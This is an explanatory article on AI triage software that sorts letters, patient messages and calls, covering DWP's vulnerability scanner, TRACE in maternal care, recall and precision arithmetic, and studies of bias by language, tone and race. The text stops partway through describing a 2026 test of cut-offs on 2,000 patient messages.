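# AI triage systems that decide which person sees a request

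## What AI triage systems do and where they are used

An AI triage system is software that sorts incoming requests and so determines who sees each one, when, or whether anyone does. A request can be anything sent in for a person to act on, such as a message, a phone call, an application, a tip or an alert from another machine. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Triage in Software Engineering*, trace the word to the French *trier*, to sort. French medical services used it for sorting casualties when there were too few doctors and supplies to treat everyone at once. Hospitals still sort patients this way, and many other organisations now use software to help sort requests.

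### One letter among 25,000

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays state benefits and pensions, receives about 25,000 letters a day that are not on its own forms. One might come from a claimant who reports a new address and adds, near the end, that they have been thinking about suicide. *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, a transparency record that DWP published in November 2025, describes the route such a letter takes.

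The mail unit scans the letter. Software converts the scan, including any handwriting, into text and removes personal details. It then checks the text for eight kinds of vulnerability, such as suicide and self-harm, domestic abuse and financial hardship. If it detects one, the letter's reference number and the kind of vulnerability go on a daily list. An analytics team assesses the list and passes each case to the right benefit office or to a team that supports vulnerable claimants. Staff there can read the scanned letter and decide whether to step in. If the software detects no vulnerability, a second tool gives the letter one of nine subject labels, such as "change of address", and staff send it to the office that deals with that benefit.

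If the scanner flags the sentence about suicide, a trained person may look at the letter within a day or so. If it classifies the letter as a change of address, that sentence waits until whoever updates the address reads that far. DWP describes the scanner as an addition to its ordinary casework, not a replacement for it. That is fair in that somebody should open the letter either way, but the scanner affects who opens it, how soon, and what they expect to find.

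### Five kinds of output

The two DWP tools produce a subject label and a list of urgent cases. Across all fields, triage software produces five kinds of output, which are worth distinguishing because each goes wrong in a different way.

A request's category describes what it is about but does not determine how urgent it is. This distinction is central to the interview study *Inbox message prioritization and management approaches in primary care* (Apathy, Hicks and colleagues, 2024). The study's example is "logistics", a common label in research on patients' messages. It covers messages from a patient who wants an urgent appointment because an illness has flared up, a patient cancelling a future visit, and a patient who will be ten minutes late.

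A priority determines a request's place in the queue. Sometimes it is a flag that marks a request as urgent or in need of a particular kind of attention. For example, claimants of Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, write to their case managers in an online journal, and software highlights possibly urgent messages in red on the case manager's screen (DWP, *Urgent Journal Messages*). Emergency departments commonly use a five-level scale instead, with 1 for the most urgent patients.

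Software can also choose the person or team that handles a request. Zhao and colleagues describe tools that match a bug report to the part of the program it probably concerns, and others that match it directly to the developer best placed to fix it.

Some systems also write a note or summary that reaches the person along with the request. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (2026), an economic study of three US emergency departments, covers software that shows the nurse a recommended triage level and a written explanation of the facts behind it. The nurse can choose another level. ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, has a language model write a summary that analysts see before they turn to the details of a tip, according to *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, an entry in the Department of Homeland Security's list of its AI uses.

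Finally, a triage system can close a request or divert it elsewhere. Britain is introducing a system that diverts calls on 101, the police number for non-emergencies. Software works out why a person is calling and redirects calls that belong to another body before they join the police queue. According to the government's *AI to slash 101 wait times and free vital police time*, callers hear the reason the system has identified and must accept or reject it, and any doubtful call goes straight to the police. A diverted request may never be seen by anyone at the organisation the person first contacted.

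One system often produces several of these outputs. Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, uses software in Northern California that labels patients' messages by content, marks some for expedited review, and sorts them among phone staff, medical assistants, pharmacists and physicians. Liu, Kaercher and colleagues (2024), in *Content of Patient Electronic Messages to Physicians in a Large Integrated System*, counted 4.7 million messages over five months of 2023. The software gave 77.6% of them at least one label and marked 7.6%, about 359,000, as "emergent". Regional staff resolved nearly a third of the messages they evaluated before those messages reached the patient's own doctor. The study has no comparison group, so it cannot show how much the labels contributed to this.

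### Recall, precision and missed cases

Software for spotting urgent requests usually gives each one a score and flags those above a cut-off that the organisation picks. DWP's journal software does this for around two million messages a month, and the department has published two measures of the software's performance in 2024.

Recall is the share of truly urgent requests that the system flags (medical papers call it sensitivity). For the journal software it was 79.7%. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are truly urgent, and here it was 15.3%. Applied to 100,000 messages of which 1,000 are urgent, those percentages give these counts:

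| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly urgent | 797 | 203 | 1,000 |
| Not urgent | 4,412 | 94,588 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,209 | 94,791 | 100,000 |

The figure of 1,000 is an assumption. DWP built the model on 53,635 urgent messages and a random sample of about 5.35 million others. Urgent messages made up about one in a hundred of that data, but the true rate can't be worked out from it. If urgent messages are rarer, 797, 203 and 4,412 all shrink by the same proportion.

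The system flagged 797 of the 1,000 urgent messages, a recall of about 80%. It flagged 5,209 messages in total, so its precision is about 15%, and a case manager who opens 13 flagged messages will find about two that are urgent. DWP regards that as normal for such a rare event. The system missed the other 203 urgent messages, which make up about one in every 470 unflagged messages. A lower cut-off would catch some of them but would also flag many more ordinary messages.

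Recall is also much harder to measure than precision. Staff can check precision from the flagged messages, which they read anyway, but checking recall requires knowing about urgent messages that the software did not flag. Specialist staff flagged the messages in DWP's development data, but they looked only at those containing particular key words, and the department accepts that the data may therefore label some urgent messages as non-urgent. If the 79.7% was calculated from similar labels, the true recall may well be lower.

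As a safeguard, DWP case managers still review every message and can add or remove a flag. This is an override, meaning a staff member's correction of the label or route the system gave. Staff guidance in DWP's *Journal messaging* requires staff to highlight that someone could be at risk when the system has not flagged a worrying message, but they can do this only after reading it.

### Misrouting and silent deprioritisation

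Misrouting means sending a request to a person or team that cannot or should not handle it. It wastes time, but people usually notice it because the wrong recipient opens the request, sees that it belongs elsewhere and sends it on. Software engineers use the term "bug tossing" for passing a bug report from one developer to another until it reaches someone who can fix the fault. One clinician interviewed by Apathy and colleagues similarly complained that scheduling requests went to a pool of administrative staff and then came back to the clinician when no appointment was free. Each return is recorded in a log or at least noticed by a colleague, so a manager can count them.

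Silent deprioritisation means giving a request a later place or less attention without telling the sender or any member of staff. The letter filed as a change of address is not sent back, because it is in the correct office with someone who can update an address, and nobody handling it has a reason to suspect a mistake. The claimant cannot tell whether a late reply is due to deprioritisation or ordinary slowness. Deprioritisation usually does no harm, because moving some people forward in a queue always moves others back, and most requests at the back belong there. It does harm when the system misses an urgent request. Where staff work through flagged messages first, the 203 urgent messages that the system missed in the table wait behind 4,412 flagged messages that are not urgent. In arrival order, those 203 would have had the same chance as any other message of being read early.

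Misrouted requests generally come back, but those diverted to another organisation may not. If the 101 software sends a caller to the local council by mistake, the caller may give up instead of ringing again, and so never appear in the police queue. Asking callers to confirm the system's interpretation of their request is a sensible safeguard, though it depends on a possibly distressed person noticing the error.

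### Where organisations use triage software

Health systems sort patients' written messages, as Kaiser does, and increasingly their calls. *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* (Hughes, 2026) reports that in a pilot at the North Carolina institute, a voice agent cut the share of calls going directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds. Benefit agencies sort letters and online messages. Until 2020, the UK Home Office used a tool that sorted visa applications into green, amber and red. Immigration agencies sort tips, and police forces sort calls from the public. *AI system to cut 101 waits by diverting millions of non-police calls* (Police Professional, 2026) reports that the UK's 101 police line takes around 20 million calls a year, and that the Home Office estimates four million of them concern other services.

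Emergency departments use risk scores to suggest how soon a patient needs attention. Technology companies and open-source projects sort incident tickets and bug reports; Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, handles about 300 bug reports a day. Banks rank alerts about suspicious payments for their investigators, and security teams rank alerts about possible break-ins. Machines send both kinds of alert, so no one outside will complain if one waits too long. Most people have probably encountered triage software in customer service, where help desks use it to predict from a complaint's wording whether it belongs with billing or technical support.

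### The case for triage

In all these places, staff receive more requests than they can handle, at least at busy times, so some rule has to determine who waits. Booth (2025) reported in *White Mail The DWP's automated letter reader* that DWP serves more than 20 million people, including pensioners. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes the pressure on American clinics in poorer areas. Patients send more messages than they did before the pandemic, and appointments have become harder to get, so more medical questions arrive in writing. The clinics are often short of support staff to sort those messages.

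Without software, the usual rule is arrival order. Six of the 11 clinicians in the study by Apathy and colleagues did not prioritise within the main sections of their inbox and worked through from one end to the other. They had to deal with every message eventually, so reading them all first to rank them would only have added work. Software can rank the messages without taking up a clinician's time. Anyone can understand arrival order, and nobody has to trust a score, but a patient who reports chest pain at noon may wait behind a morning's prescription refill requests.

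Careful sorting by people is slow. Before DWP had its journal software, specialist staff added the urgent flags by hand, which took over 24 hours. Mel Stride, then Work and Pensions Secretary, made the same case for the letter scanner. Big Issue quoted him as saying it could pick out the most vulnerable people from a day's post "in just a few hours" with technology that "massively outperforms human beings". The claim about speed is easy to believe, but DWP's record of the scanner includes no recall or precision figures to support the claim about performance.

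People are also inconsistent. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* examined 5.3 million emergency visits at Kaiser Permanente hospitals, where staff sorted patients on a standard five-level scale. By the study's definitions, staff put 32.2% of patients at the wrong level, rating 3.3% as less urgent than they were and 28.9% as more urgent. A fair evaluation of triage software would therefore compare it with staff who miss some urgent cases and overrate the urgency of many others.

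By that standard, the software looks promising on speed and ranking. In the three emergency departments that used the nurse's decision tool, the median stay fell from 311 minutes to 292, and the researchers attribute about 16 minutes of the drop to the tool. Their team, which included staff of the diagnostics company Danaher, compared stays before and after the tool was introduced in a single health system. These figures measure length of stay, not patients' health.

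Ashour and El-Banna (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, reviewed 27 studies of AI triage and remote triage. Pooling four studies of adult emergency patients, they found that when one patient became critically ill and another did not, the software gave the critically ill patient the higher score about 87% of the time. They warn that ranking patients well does not establish better results for patients, or even better decisions at any particular cut-off. Under their assumptions about how common critical illness is and where the cut-off lies, they project that AI-assisted triage could mean 12 to 38 fewer missed critical cases and 45 to 120 more false alarms per 10,000 visits.

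## How a message is turned into a label

Triage software can label a message by searching for telltale phrases, comparing the text with a list of possible labels, or pulling out the facts and applying written rules to them. DWP searches for phrases in Universal Credit journal messages and uses a general language model on its letters. Noora Health, a non-profit that supports patients and their families in India, uses a language model to pick out symptoms, then applies rules its clinicians wrote. The three designs miss different messages and differ in how easily staff can find out what went wrong.

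### Searching for phrases

DWP's journal software works from a list of words and phrases, each with a weight. It searches every incoming message for them, adds up the weights of those it finds, and converts the total into an estimated probability that the message is urgent. If the probability is above the cut-off, it flags the message. Statisticians call this logistic regression. With *s* for the total, including a fixed starting value, the probability is

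$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

DWP has not published its phrases or weights, so this example uses invented ones. The starting value is −4.6, which gives a message with none of the phrases a 1% chance of being urgent. "Evicted" has a weight of 3.0 and "tonight" a weight of 0.8. A claimant who writes "landlord has evicted us, nowhere to go tonight" gets a total of −0.8 and a probability of 31%. One who writes "landlord has thrown us out, nowhere to go tonight" gets −3.8 and 2%. With a cut-off of 10%, the software would flag only the first message, though both claimants are in the same situation.

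A computer sets DWP's weights by fitting them to past messages that staff had sorted into urgent and non-urgent. It uses 80% of the messages for fitting and the other 20% for testing. "Thrown us out" would get a high weight only if staff had flagged enough messages containing it.

This is a cheap way to process two million messages a month. DWP's data scientists can look up which phrases pushed a message over the cut-off and add new phrases when they retrain the model. The department considered large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots, but does not currently use them for this task.

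The software's main weakness is that it considers only the words of a single message. If a claimant reported a violent partner last week and now writes "it's happened again", the new message may score close to zero. DWP accepts that ignoring context may cause errors, and notes that it also reduces the amount of sensitive information the tool processes.

DWP also lists non-standard spelling as a risk. It probably increased that risk by removing very rare words and phrases when it prepared the data, since any particular misspelling is likely to be rare. The department points out that the software only sets priorities and that staff reply to every message, but a claimant who writes "evictid" may wait longer for the reply.

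### Why the recall figure may be too high

The published recall of 79.7% for 2024 is only as reliable as the labels it was measured against. The specialist staff who labelled DWP's messages flagged only those with particular key words, so urgent messages without those words went into the data as non-urgent.

Training treats these messages as examples of ordinary ones, so their wording gets little or no weight. When DWP tests the model on messages labelled the same way, failing to flag such a message counts as correct.

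To see how large the effect could be, suppose that the 1,000 urgent messages in the earlier table, of which the software flagged 797, all contain a key word. Suppose also that there are another 250 urgent messages with no key word, and that the software flags 25 of them. True recall is then 822 out of 1,250, or 66%, but measured recall is still 79.7% because the extra 250 are wrongly labeled as not urgent and left out of the calculation. Measured precision is slightly too low, at 15.3% instead of 15.8%, because the 25 flagged messages are counted as false alarms.

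The 250 is a guess. If the key words covered nearly everything that distressed people write, the real number could be small. The 2024 figure may also be based on better labels, since case managers can flag messages that the software missed and DWP keeps those flags for retraining. But DWP does not explain how it labelled the messages behind the figure, and a busy case manager who has just dealt with an urgent message has little reason to go back and flag it.

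DWP's routine monitoring would not necessarily reveal the problem either. Its dashboard tracks accuracy and precision, and the department can retrain the model if either becomes unacceptable. Accuracy, the share of all messages that get the right label, is a poor measure of how well software detects rare events. In the earlier table it is 95.4%, but software that flagged nothing would reach 99%. Precision covers only flagged messages, so it does not change when the software misses urgent messages because of their wording. To estimate true recall, staff would have to read a sample of unflagged messages.

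### Comparing a letter with a list of labels

DWP labels its letters using a version of BART, a language model from Facebook's AI laboratory, that other people had already trained to compare pairs of sentences. Given two pieces of text, the model estimates whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. A developer can use this to sort letters by writing each label as a sentence, such as "this letter is about domestic abuse", and giving the model the letter as the first text and the sentence as the second. If the estimated probability that the letter implies the sentence is above a threshold, the letter gets that label.

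This is called zero-shot classification, because the model needs no labelled examples of the task. It avoids the key-word problem in the journal data and can handle wording nobody anticipated. "Landlord has thrown us out" has a good chance of matching a label about hardship even though the two share no words. However, nobody can look up why a letter got its label, because the model's roughly 406 million weights were learned in training, not assigned by a person. DWP's developers could adjust only the thresholds and the wording of the labels.

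Two steps come before BART, and either can spoil the result. One converts the scan, including any handwriting, into text. DWP describes the conversion as highly precise and the scans as good enough, but gives no error rate. In the other, the software redacts personal details, which DWP says include protected characteristics. In British law these include disability and pregnancy, so thorough redaction could remove the fact that makes a letter worrying. DWP does not explain how it handles such cases.

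Before launch, DWP's developers, most of them from the consultancy Accenture, ran small tests using at least 15 synthetic documents per theme, some publicly available examples and two redacted real letters. For the vulnerability scanner, the synthetic documents came from dummy letters supplied by the team that leads on vulnerable customers. The developers measured precision and recall, adjusted the labels and thresholds, and made sure the model handled the test documents without failure.

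Testing a scanner on 15 documents per theme can't establish much. A scanner that missed one in ten letters about domestic abuse would still get all 15 right about one time in five (0.9 to the power of 15 is 0.21). This calculation also assumes the test letters resemble real ones. Staff writing a dummy letter about abuse know what it is meant to contain and will probably make it fairly clear, but a real claimant may mention a partner's temper once, in a letter about something else.

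After these tests, DWP ran the tools in a controlled live setting, where staff checked the output every day and adjusted the thresholds further. This is a much better test than the synthetic one, and DWP reports that precision improved. If staff improved it by raising the thresholds, which is the usual way, the scanner will also have missed more letters. Staff would have had to read letters the scanner had not flagged to find those, and DWP does not mention doing so. DWP says it identified no key risk at any stage.

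### Extracting symptoms and applying rules

Noora Health's nurses answer more than 50,000 medical questions a month on WhatsApp, mostly about pregnancy and newborns. Their most urgent job is to spot patients who need in-person care immediately. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes two generations of software that helps the nurses do this. Nearly all of the research team work at Noora.

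The first system gave a language model the message and a list of danger signs and asked whether the message was an emergency. To find out why the model had made a mistake, staff had to read its written reasoning one message at a time. Any change to the instructions could also make the model worse at something else, so the team had to repeat the full evaluation each time.

In the new system, TRACE, a language model (Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash) translates the message into English and picks out symptoms from a fixed set of 184. Clinicians wrote a vocabulary that links 745 everyday phrasings to these symptoms. For example, "Bachcha move nahi kar raha", a mix of Hindi and English meaning that the baby isn't moving, becomes "reduced fetal movement". The model also records context such as the stage of pregnancy. Ordinary program code, not the model, then decides whether the case is an emergency by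 applying rules to the symptoms, the context and the patient's stored profile.

The clinicians first wrote 231 rules. Of these, 141 depend on symptoms alone. For example, a seizure is always an emergency. The other 90 need a second symptom or some fact about the patient. Burning urination during pregnancy is an emergency only if the patient also has a fever, and reduced fetal movement is an emergency only in the second or third trimester.

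The team compared four versions, all using the same language model and translations, to see which part of the design helped. Two clinicians independently labelled 769 real messages. They agreed on 83%, and the team used the senior clinician's label where they differed. The team used 342 messages to refine the instructions and kept 427, including 147 emergencies, for the final test. The table gives recall, precision and F1, which combines the two and is low if either is low. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

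| Design | Emergencies caught (of 147) | False alarms | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model decides, with a list of danger signs (the old system) | 83 | 44 | 0.565 | 0.654 | 0.606 |
| Language model decides, with the clinicians' rules | 123 | 87 | 0.837 | 0.586 | 0.689 |
| TRACE without context from the message | 119 | 71 | 0.810 | 0.626 | 0.706 |
| TRACE | 119 | 73 | 0.810 | 0.620 | 0.702 |

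TRACE missed 28 of 147 emergencies, compared with 64 for the old system, but raised 29 more false alarms. Most of the improvement came from writing the rules down. Giving the rules to the old system's language model raised its recall from 0.565 to 0.837, slightly above TRACE's, though the sample is too small to show which is better. Having the model infer context made no measurable difference.

TRACE costs about 50% more per message than the version with rules, and the argument for using it is that staff can trace its mistakes. One pregnant woman wrote that her blood pressure had risen to 167. The model correctly extracted severe hypertension, but TRACE did not flag the message because the relevant rule covered only women enrolled as high-risk. Clinicians can fix that by widening the rule. Another woman wrote that nine months had passed and so had the date of her operation, and TRACE missed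 this because its vocabulary had no entry for an overdue pregnancy. In a third case the model itself made the mistake. A woman asked what to do if there were swelling on her unborn baby's lungs, and the model recorded that she had trouble breathing.

Clinicians have added 48 rules since the launch in June 2026 without needing the engineers to run a new evaluation. Jagga and colleagues count this as a major advantage, and it does let staff correct known mistakes quickly. But a new rule can also introduce errors. In one case they analyse, a rule that treats any prolonged bleeding after birth as an emergency set off a false alarm. Without a fresh test, the clinicians will learn about such rules only from complaints and corrections.

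By the time of the paper, TRACE had sorted 152,421 messages and flagged 28,535 of them, or 18.7%. Nurses marked 17.8% of the flags as false alarms. This rate is hard to compare with the 38% in the test. The live messages must be easier on average, because TRACE flagged 26% of the non-emergency messages in the test but only 18.7% of all live messages. Nurses may also be leaving some false alarms uncorrected. The team acknowledges that nurses work under time pressure and do not always follow the protocol when they correct a label.

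The claim about missed emergencies depends even more on nurses' corrections. A missed emergency is counted only if a nurse reads the unflagged message, recognises the danger and corrects the label. Jagga and colleagues give no count, and report only that nurses have not found more missed emergencies than before. If the improvement in the test had carried over to live use, nurses should have found far fewer. Perhaps they did and the team is being cautious, or perhaps nurses' corrections are too patchy to show the change. The team plans to have the corrections checked for clinical accuracy.

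### Spelling, script and language

All of these systems depend on how people write, and their labeling errors mostly affect people who write differently from whoever supplied the phrases, labels or training text.

Many people in India type their own language in the Roman alphabet, which can make AI triage less accurate. In *Script Gap*, Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) tested eight language models on 3,153 real messages to a maternal health service in English, Nepali and five Indian languages. The models had to label each message as an emergency, a non-emergency, or too vague to tell. On a combined score for all three labels, the better models scored one to eight points lower on romanized messages than on messages in the language's own script. The gap reached 24 points for Nepali, and even a model built for Indian languages scored nearly seven points lower on romanized messages.

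Romanization mainly caused the models to call many more messages too vague. When a woman asked in romanized Hindi what she should and shouldn't do in her eighth month, GPT-4o answered that the message was too vague, but it had no difficulty with a similar question in Marathi script. The four best models caught about the same share of emergencies in native script (66.8%) as in Roman letters (65.4%). Among real emergencies, the share labelled too vague rose from 11.9% to 19.4%, while the share wrongly labelled as non-emergencies fell. The harm therefore depends on what the organisation does with vague messages. Romanized emergencies may be slightly safer than those in native script if a nurse reads vague messages promptly and asks a question, but the women who wrote them wait longer if vague messages go to the back of the queue.

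People who type in Roman letters might also write about different things, so the researchers had GPT-4o translate the same 453 English health prompts, which physicians had already sorted by urgency, into both scripts. The models still scored 5.4 points lower on average on the romanized versions. For Kannada and Telugu, the models mostly failed to understand the text. For Hindi, judging by the reasoning they wrote, they usually understood it but then chose the wrong label.

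Converting romanized messages into native script before sorting them closed most of the gap. But when the researchers made GPT-4o convert every message and then reason step by step, it caught only 51.7% of the romanized emergencies, down from 64.3%. Converting only the messages that the model had first called too vague worked best, raising the figure to 69.3%. TRACE translates every message into English before extracting symptoms. Its recall in the test ranged from 0.73 in Punjabi to 0.87 in Telugu, but the Punjabi figure is based on 11 emergencies, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

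A model can also interpret a message correctly and still use its language as information about the patient. In *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) described a 38-year-old with two weeks of headache, blurred vision and morning nausea to Gemini 3.5 Flash in six languages, 30 times in each. The model's average severity rating was between 7.7 and 8.0 out of 10 in every language, but it recommended the emergency room in 30% of the English and Arabic runs, 13% of the Spanish ones, and none of the Japanese or Hindi ones.

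Wong's explanation is that the model guesses the patient's country from the language and applies that country's habits. Two further tests support this. Adding a sentence that placed the patient in the United States raised the Hindi figure from 0% to 73%, and placing the English-speaking patient in Tokyo lowered the English figure from 30% to 7%. The guess may be harmless or even helpful for a patient in Delhi, but a Hindi speaker in San Francisco gets the wrong country's advice. Country can't explain all the differences between languages, though, because with the American location added, the model recommended the emergency room in 97% of Chinese runs and only 40% of English ones. The experiment covers one set of symptoms and one model, with no doctors for comparison, so it can't show which rate is right. A triage system could avoid the guess by asking where the patient is.

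Dialect has had less attention. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that six language models preferred standard English continuations even when the preceding text was in African American English. Given a real tweet, one model favoured "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room". This suggests that the models treat the dialect as a departure from the norm, but the paper did not test triage, and a preference for one phrasing does not mean that a model misjudges urgency. Voice systems can also mishear a caller before any sorting begins.

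### Tone and typing errors

Other experiments keep the medical facts the same and change only how the patient comes across. In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues rewrote patients' questions in nine ways, such as adding typing errors or extra spaces, making the tone anxious or dramatic, or swapping the patient's gender. They then checked whether four language models gave different advice across versions about managing at home, seeing a clinician, or having a test or referral.

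When the researchers altered the text of a message, the models' advice on managing at home changed about seven percentage points more often than when they reran the same text. Typing errors alone raised the rate by about that much, and a dramatic tone raised it by nearly 13 points. Many of the changes were towards less care. After the researchers inserted extra spaces, the models also made about 7% more errors for women than for men. The researchers used language models for much of the work, including rewriting some of the questions and extracting the answers, so some of the apparent changes may come from the method.

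*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, compared five models with ten physicians, who made 7,356 judgements. On the original cases, GPT-4o agreed with the majority view of three physicians 91.7% of the time, and the physicians agreed with it 90.5% of the time. When the patient's tone became more dramatic, accuracy fell by 10 points for GPT-4o and by 16 for Qwen2.5, an open model from China.

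A rewrite can accidentally change the medical picture and make a different answer reasonable, so the team looked separately at cases where the physicians' majority view had stayed the same. GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by 3.6 points there and Qwen2.5's by 13, while the physicians' barely moved. The physicians' steadiness is not evidence in their favour, because the researchers chose the cases for it, but the drop in the models' accuracy is still informative.

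The two studies found opposite tendencies. In the 2025 study, altered wording tended to make the models recommend less care. In the 2026 study, the models tended to recommend more care than necessary, especially after the rewriting. The studies used different models and mostly different ways of collecting answers. An organisation therefore can't correct for the problem simply by lowering a cut-off for badly typed messages, and has to test its own software on its own patients' writing.

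### Race, sex and income

The same method works for a patient's stated background. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of a set of real emergency records, varying only the patient's sex (two) and racial group (six). They asked seven models to assign each version the usual level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. GPT-4o mini showed the widest gap, giving Native Hawaiian women an average of 2.38 and White men with identical symptoms 3.05.

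In Lee and colleagues' study, five of the seven models gave priorities that varied with race to a statistically significant degree, often in the opposite direction to the familiar inequalities in health care. The exceptions were Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini, a model that reasons at length before answering. The paper's averages contradict its statement that White men came last in every model. GPT-4o, for example, gave the lowest priority to American Indian patients. Telling GPT-4o mini to think step by step cut the gap between Native Hawaiian women and White men to about a quarter of a level. Step-by-step reasoning did not make the models better at triage overall, so a hospital might choose it for fairness without gaining accuracy.

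A larger experiment also varied income and housing. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes how Mahmud Omar and colleagues ran 1,000 emergency cases through nine models, giving each case 32 different patient backgrounds. The models recommended scans such as CT or MRI more often for high-income patients, and no further testing more often for low-income patients. According to a summary in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, they also recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often for cases labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessment for LGBTQIA+ patients roughly six to seven times as often as for others.

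*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, on 60 written cases. The researchers varied the patient's race and sex, the barriers to care, and whether a relative had commented on the symptoms. Race and sex made no difference to the advice, but the relative's comment made a large difference.

These experiments isolate the effect of labels such as race or income very well, but people who write to a clinic or a benefits office rarely state them. A model is more likely to infer them from spelling, vocabulary and language, so tests of those features matter more for written messages. Most of the models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse.

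### How people sort the same messages

Human triage treats groups differently too. At Boston Medical Center, nurses read incoming messages and either answer them or pass them to someone else, including the patient's doctor. In *Differences in Care Team Response to Patient Portal Messages by Patient Race*, Tang, Mishuris and colleagues (2024) examined 57,704 conversations that patients started in 2021. After adjusting for age, illness, language, insurance, neighbourhood and department, they found that Black patients were 3.95 percentage points less likely than White patients to get a reply from a senior doctor, and 3.01 points more likely to get one from a nurse. Hispanic patients were 2.32 points less likely than White patients to get a reply from a senior doctor. Before adjustment, White patients were slightly less likely to get any reply.

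The researchers could not see the text of the messages, so patients may have been asking for different things, and a nurse's answer may have been the right one. *Patient-Physician Messaging by Race, Ethnicity, Insurance Type, and Preferred Language* (Rotenstein, Hardy and colleagues, 2025) partly addressed this by using software to sort messages into 20 topics. It covered 1.27 million conversations at Mass General Brigham, a much larger Boston health system. White patients got a reply within one business day 68.5% of the time, Black patients 65.7% and Hispanic patients 63.9%. Adjusting for when people wrote, where they lived and characteristics such as age, illness, insurance and language cut the gap with White patients from 2.8 points to 1.3 for Black patients, and from 4.6 to 2.4 for Hispanic patients. Adjusting for the clinic as well brought both gaps to 1.1 points, so the clinic accounted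 for more of the gap for Hispanic patients than for Black patients. Adjusting for the topic of the message made little further difference.

*Emergency Department Wait Times for Urgent Evaluation by Race, Ethnicity, and Language* covers about 100,000 visits to one hospital. In those visits, Black patients, Hispanic patients and patients who preferred a language other than English waited longer to see a doctor, with adjusted differences ranging from a few minutes to over half an hour.

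These gaps are smaller than many of the shifts in the experiments on language models, but the two measure different things, so comparing them directly would be misleading. The gaps matter for software mainly because past staff decisions are the obvious source of training labels. A model trained to predict which messages nurses passed to a doctor would probably reproduce the nurses' patterns, including any unfair ones. Software can also label only the messages people send, and some patients are less likely to send any. Among patients at Mass General Brigham who had a primary care visit in 2021, 44% of those who preferred English sent a message that year, compared with 17% of those who preferred Spanish.

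### Missing checks

Few organisations that use triage software publish its errors by social group. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found four studies of AI triage in real primary care, with safe triage rates from 81% to 97.6%. None compared accuracy between social groups, although two had collected enough data to do so. *AI Triage in Primary Care* also warns that evaluations rarely account for dialect or limited English.

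Removing identifying details to protect privacy can make it harder to check whether a system works equally well for different groups. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automating Outpatients' Message Classifications* reports removing all such details from patients' messages before testing its software, and acknowledges that this limited its ability to look for differences between groups. DWP has the same difficulty with letters, since its scanner works on redacted text. It did carry out equality assessments for both of its tools, but it published only overall recall and precision for the journal software, and neither figure for the scanner. It could still compare groups for letters, because each letter keeps a reference number that leads back to the claimant's record. Analysts could take a sample, have trained staff read the originals, and see whose letters the scanner had missed.

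## How the cut-off sets what is flagged and what is missed

Triage software usually compares a score with a cut-off, whether it adds up weighted phrases or runs a language model. Requests that score below the cut-off are not flagged, and staff may read them late, briefly or never.

### Why accurate software can still raise mostly false alarms

Specificity is the share of non-urgent requests that the system leaves unflagged. Prevalence is the share of all requests that are truly urgent. Together with recall, they determine precision:

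$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{recall} \times \text{prevalence}}{\text{recall} \times \text{prevalence} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{prevalence})}$$

Precision is the share of flagged requests that are urgent. In the earlier table, DWP's journal software has a specificity of 95.5% but a precision of 15.3%, because ordinary messages outnumber urgent ones by 99 to 1.

IT security has a much worse version of the problem. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, cites a measurement at one site where only about 0.01% of daily alerts came from real attacks. At that prevalence, software with 99% recall and 99% specificity would raise about 100 false alarms for every real attack, a precision of about 1%. Raising recall to 100% would barely change that, but raising specificity to 99.9% would increase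 precision to about 9%. When urgent cases are this rare, precision depends almost entirely on how rarely the software flags ordinary ones.

Precision also depends on what counts as one case. Hospital software for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, recalculates each patient's risk many times during a stay. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found that one widely used model had a precision of 14.5% when each hospital stay was counted once, but only about 4%, or roughly 24 false alerts for each true one, when each prediction was counted separately. A hospital can reduce repeat alerts by silencing further alerts about the same patient for some hours. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* estimated that silencing them for eight hours would cut the number of alerts substantially,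 but precision stayed low.

### A test on 2,000 patient messages

The most thorough recent test of cut-offs on written messages is a study by Basu and colleagues, published in August 2026. It used 2,000 messages that 1,679 patients in Virginia, Washington and Ohio sent to one care network between January 2023 and November 2025. The patients were on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. The researchers excluded purely administrative messages, such as refill requests.

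Three physicians read each message without seeing the software's output or one another's labels, and marked whether it contained a hazard, such as a pregnancy complication or a child's overdose. The majority label was used, and a senior physician settled the remaining disagreements. The three physicians agreed well (a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), and hazards were found in 165 messages, or 8.2%.

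The team tested 13 configurations. Seven were conventional tools, including keyword rules, logistic regression and a controller trained on recorded cases to maximise a reward. The other six were Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each with and without eight similar labelled messages as examples. The team trained the conventional tools on 570 other messages, used 710 more to set cut-offs, and fixed the cut-offs before the test.

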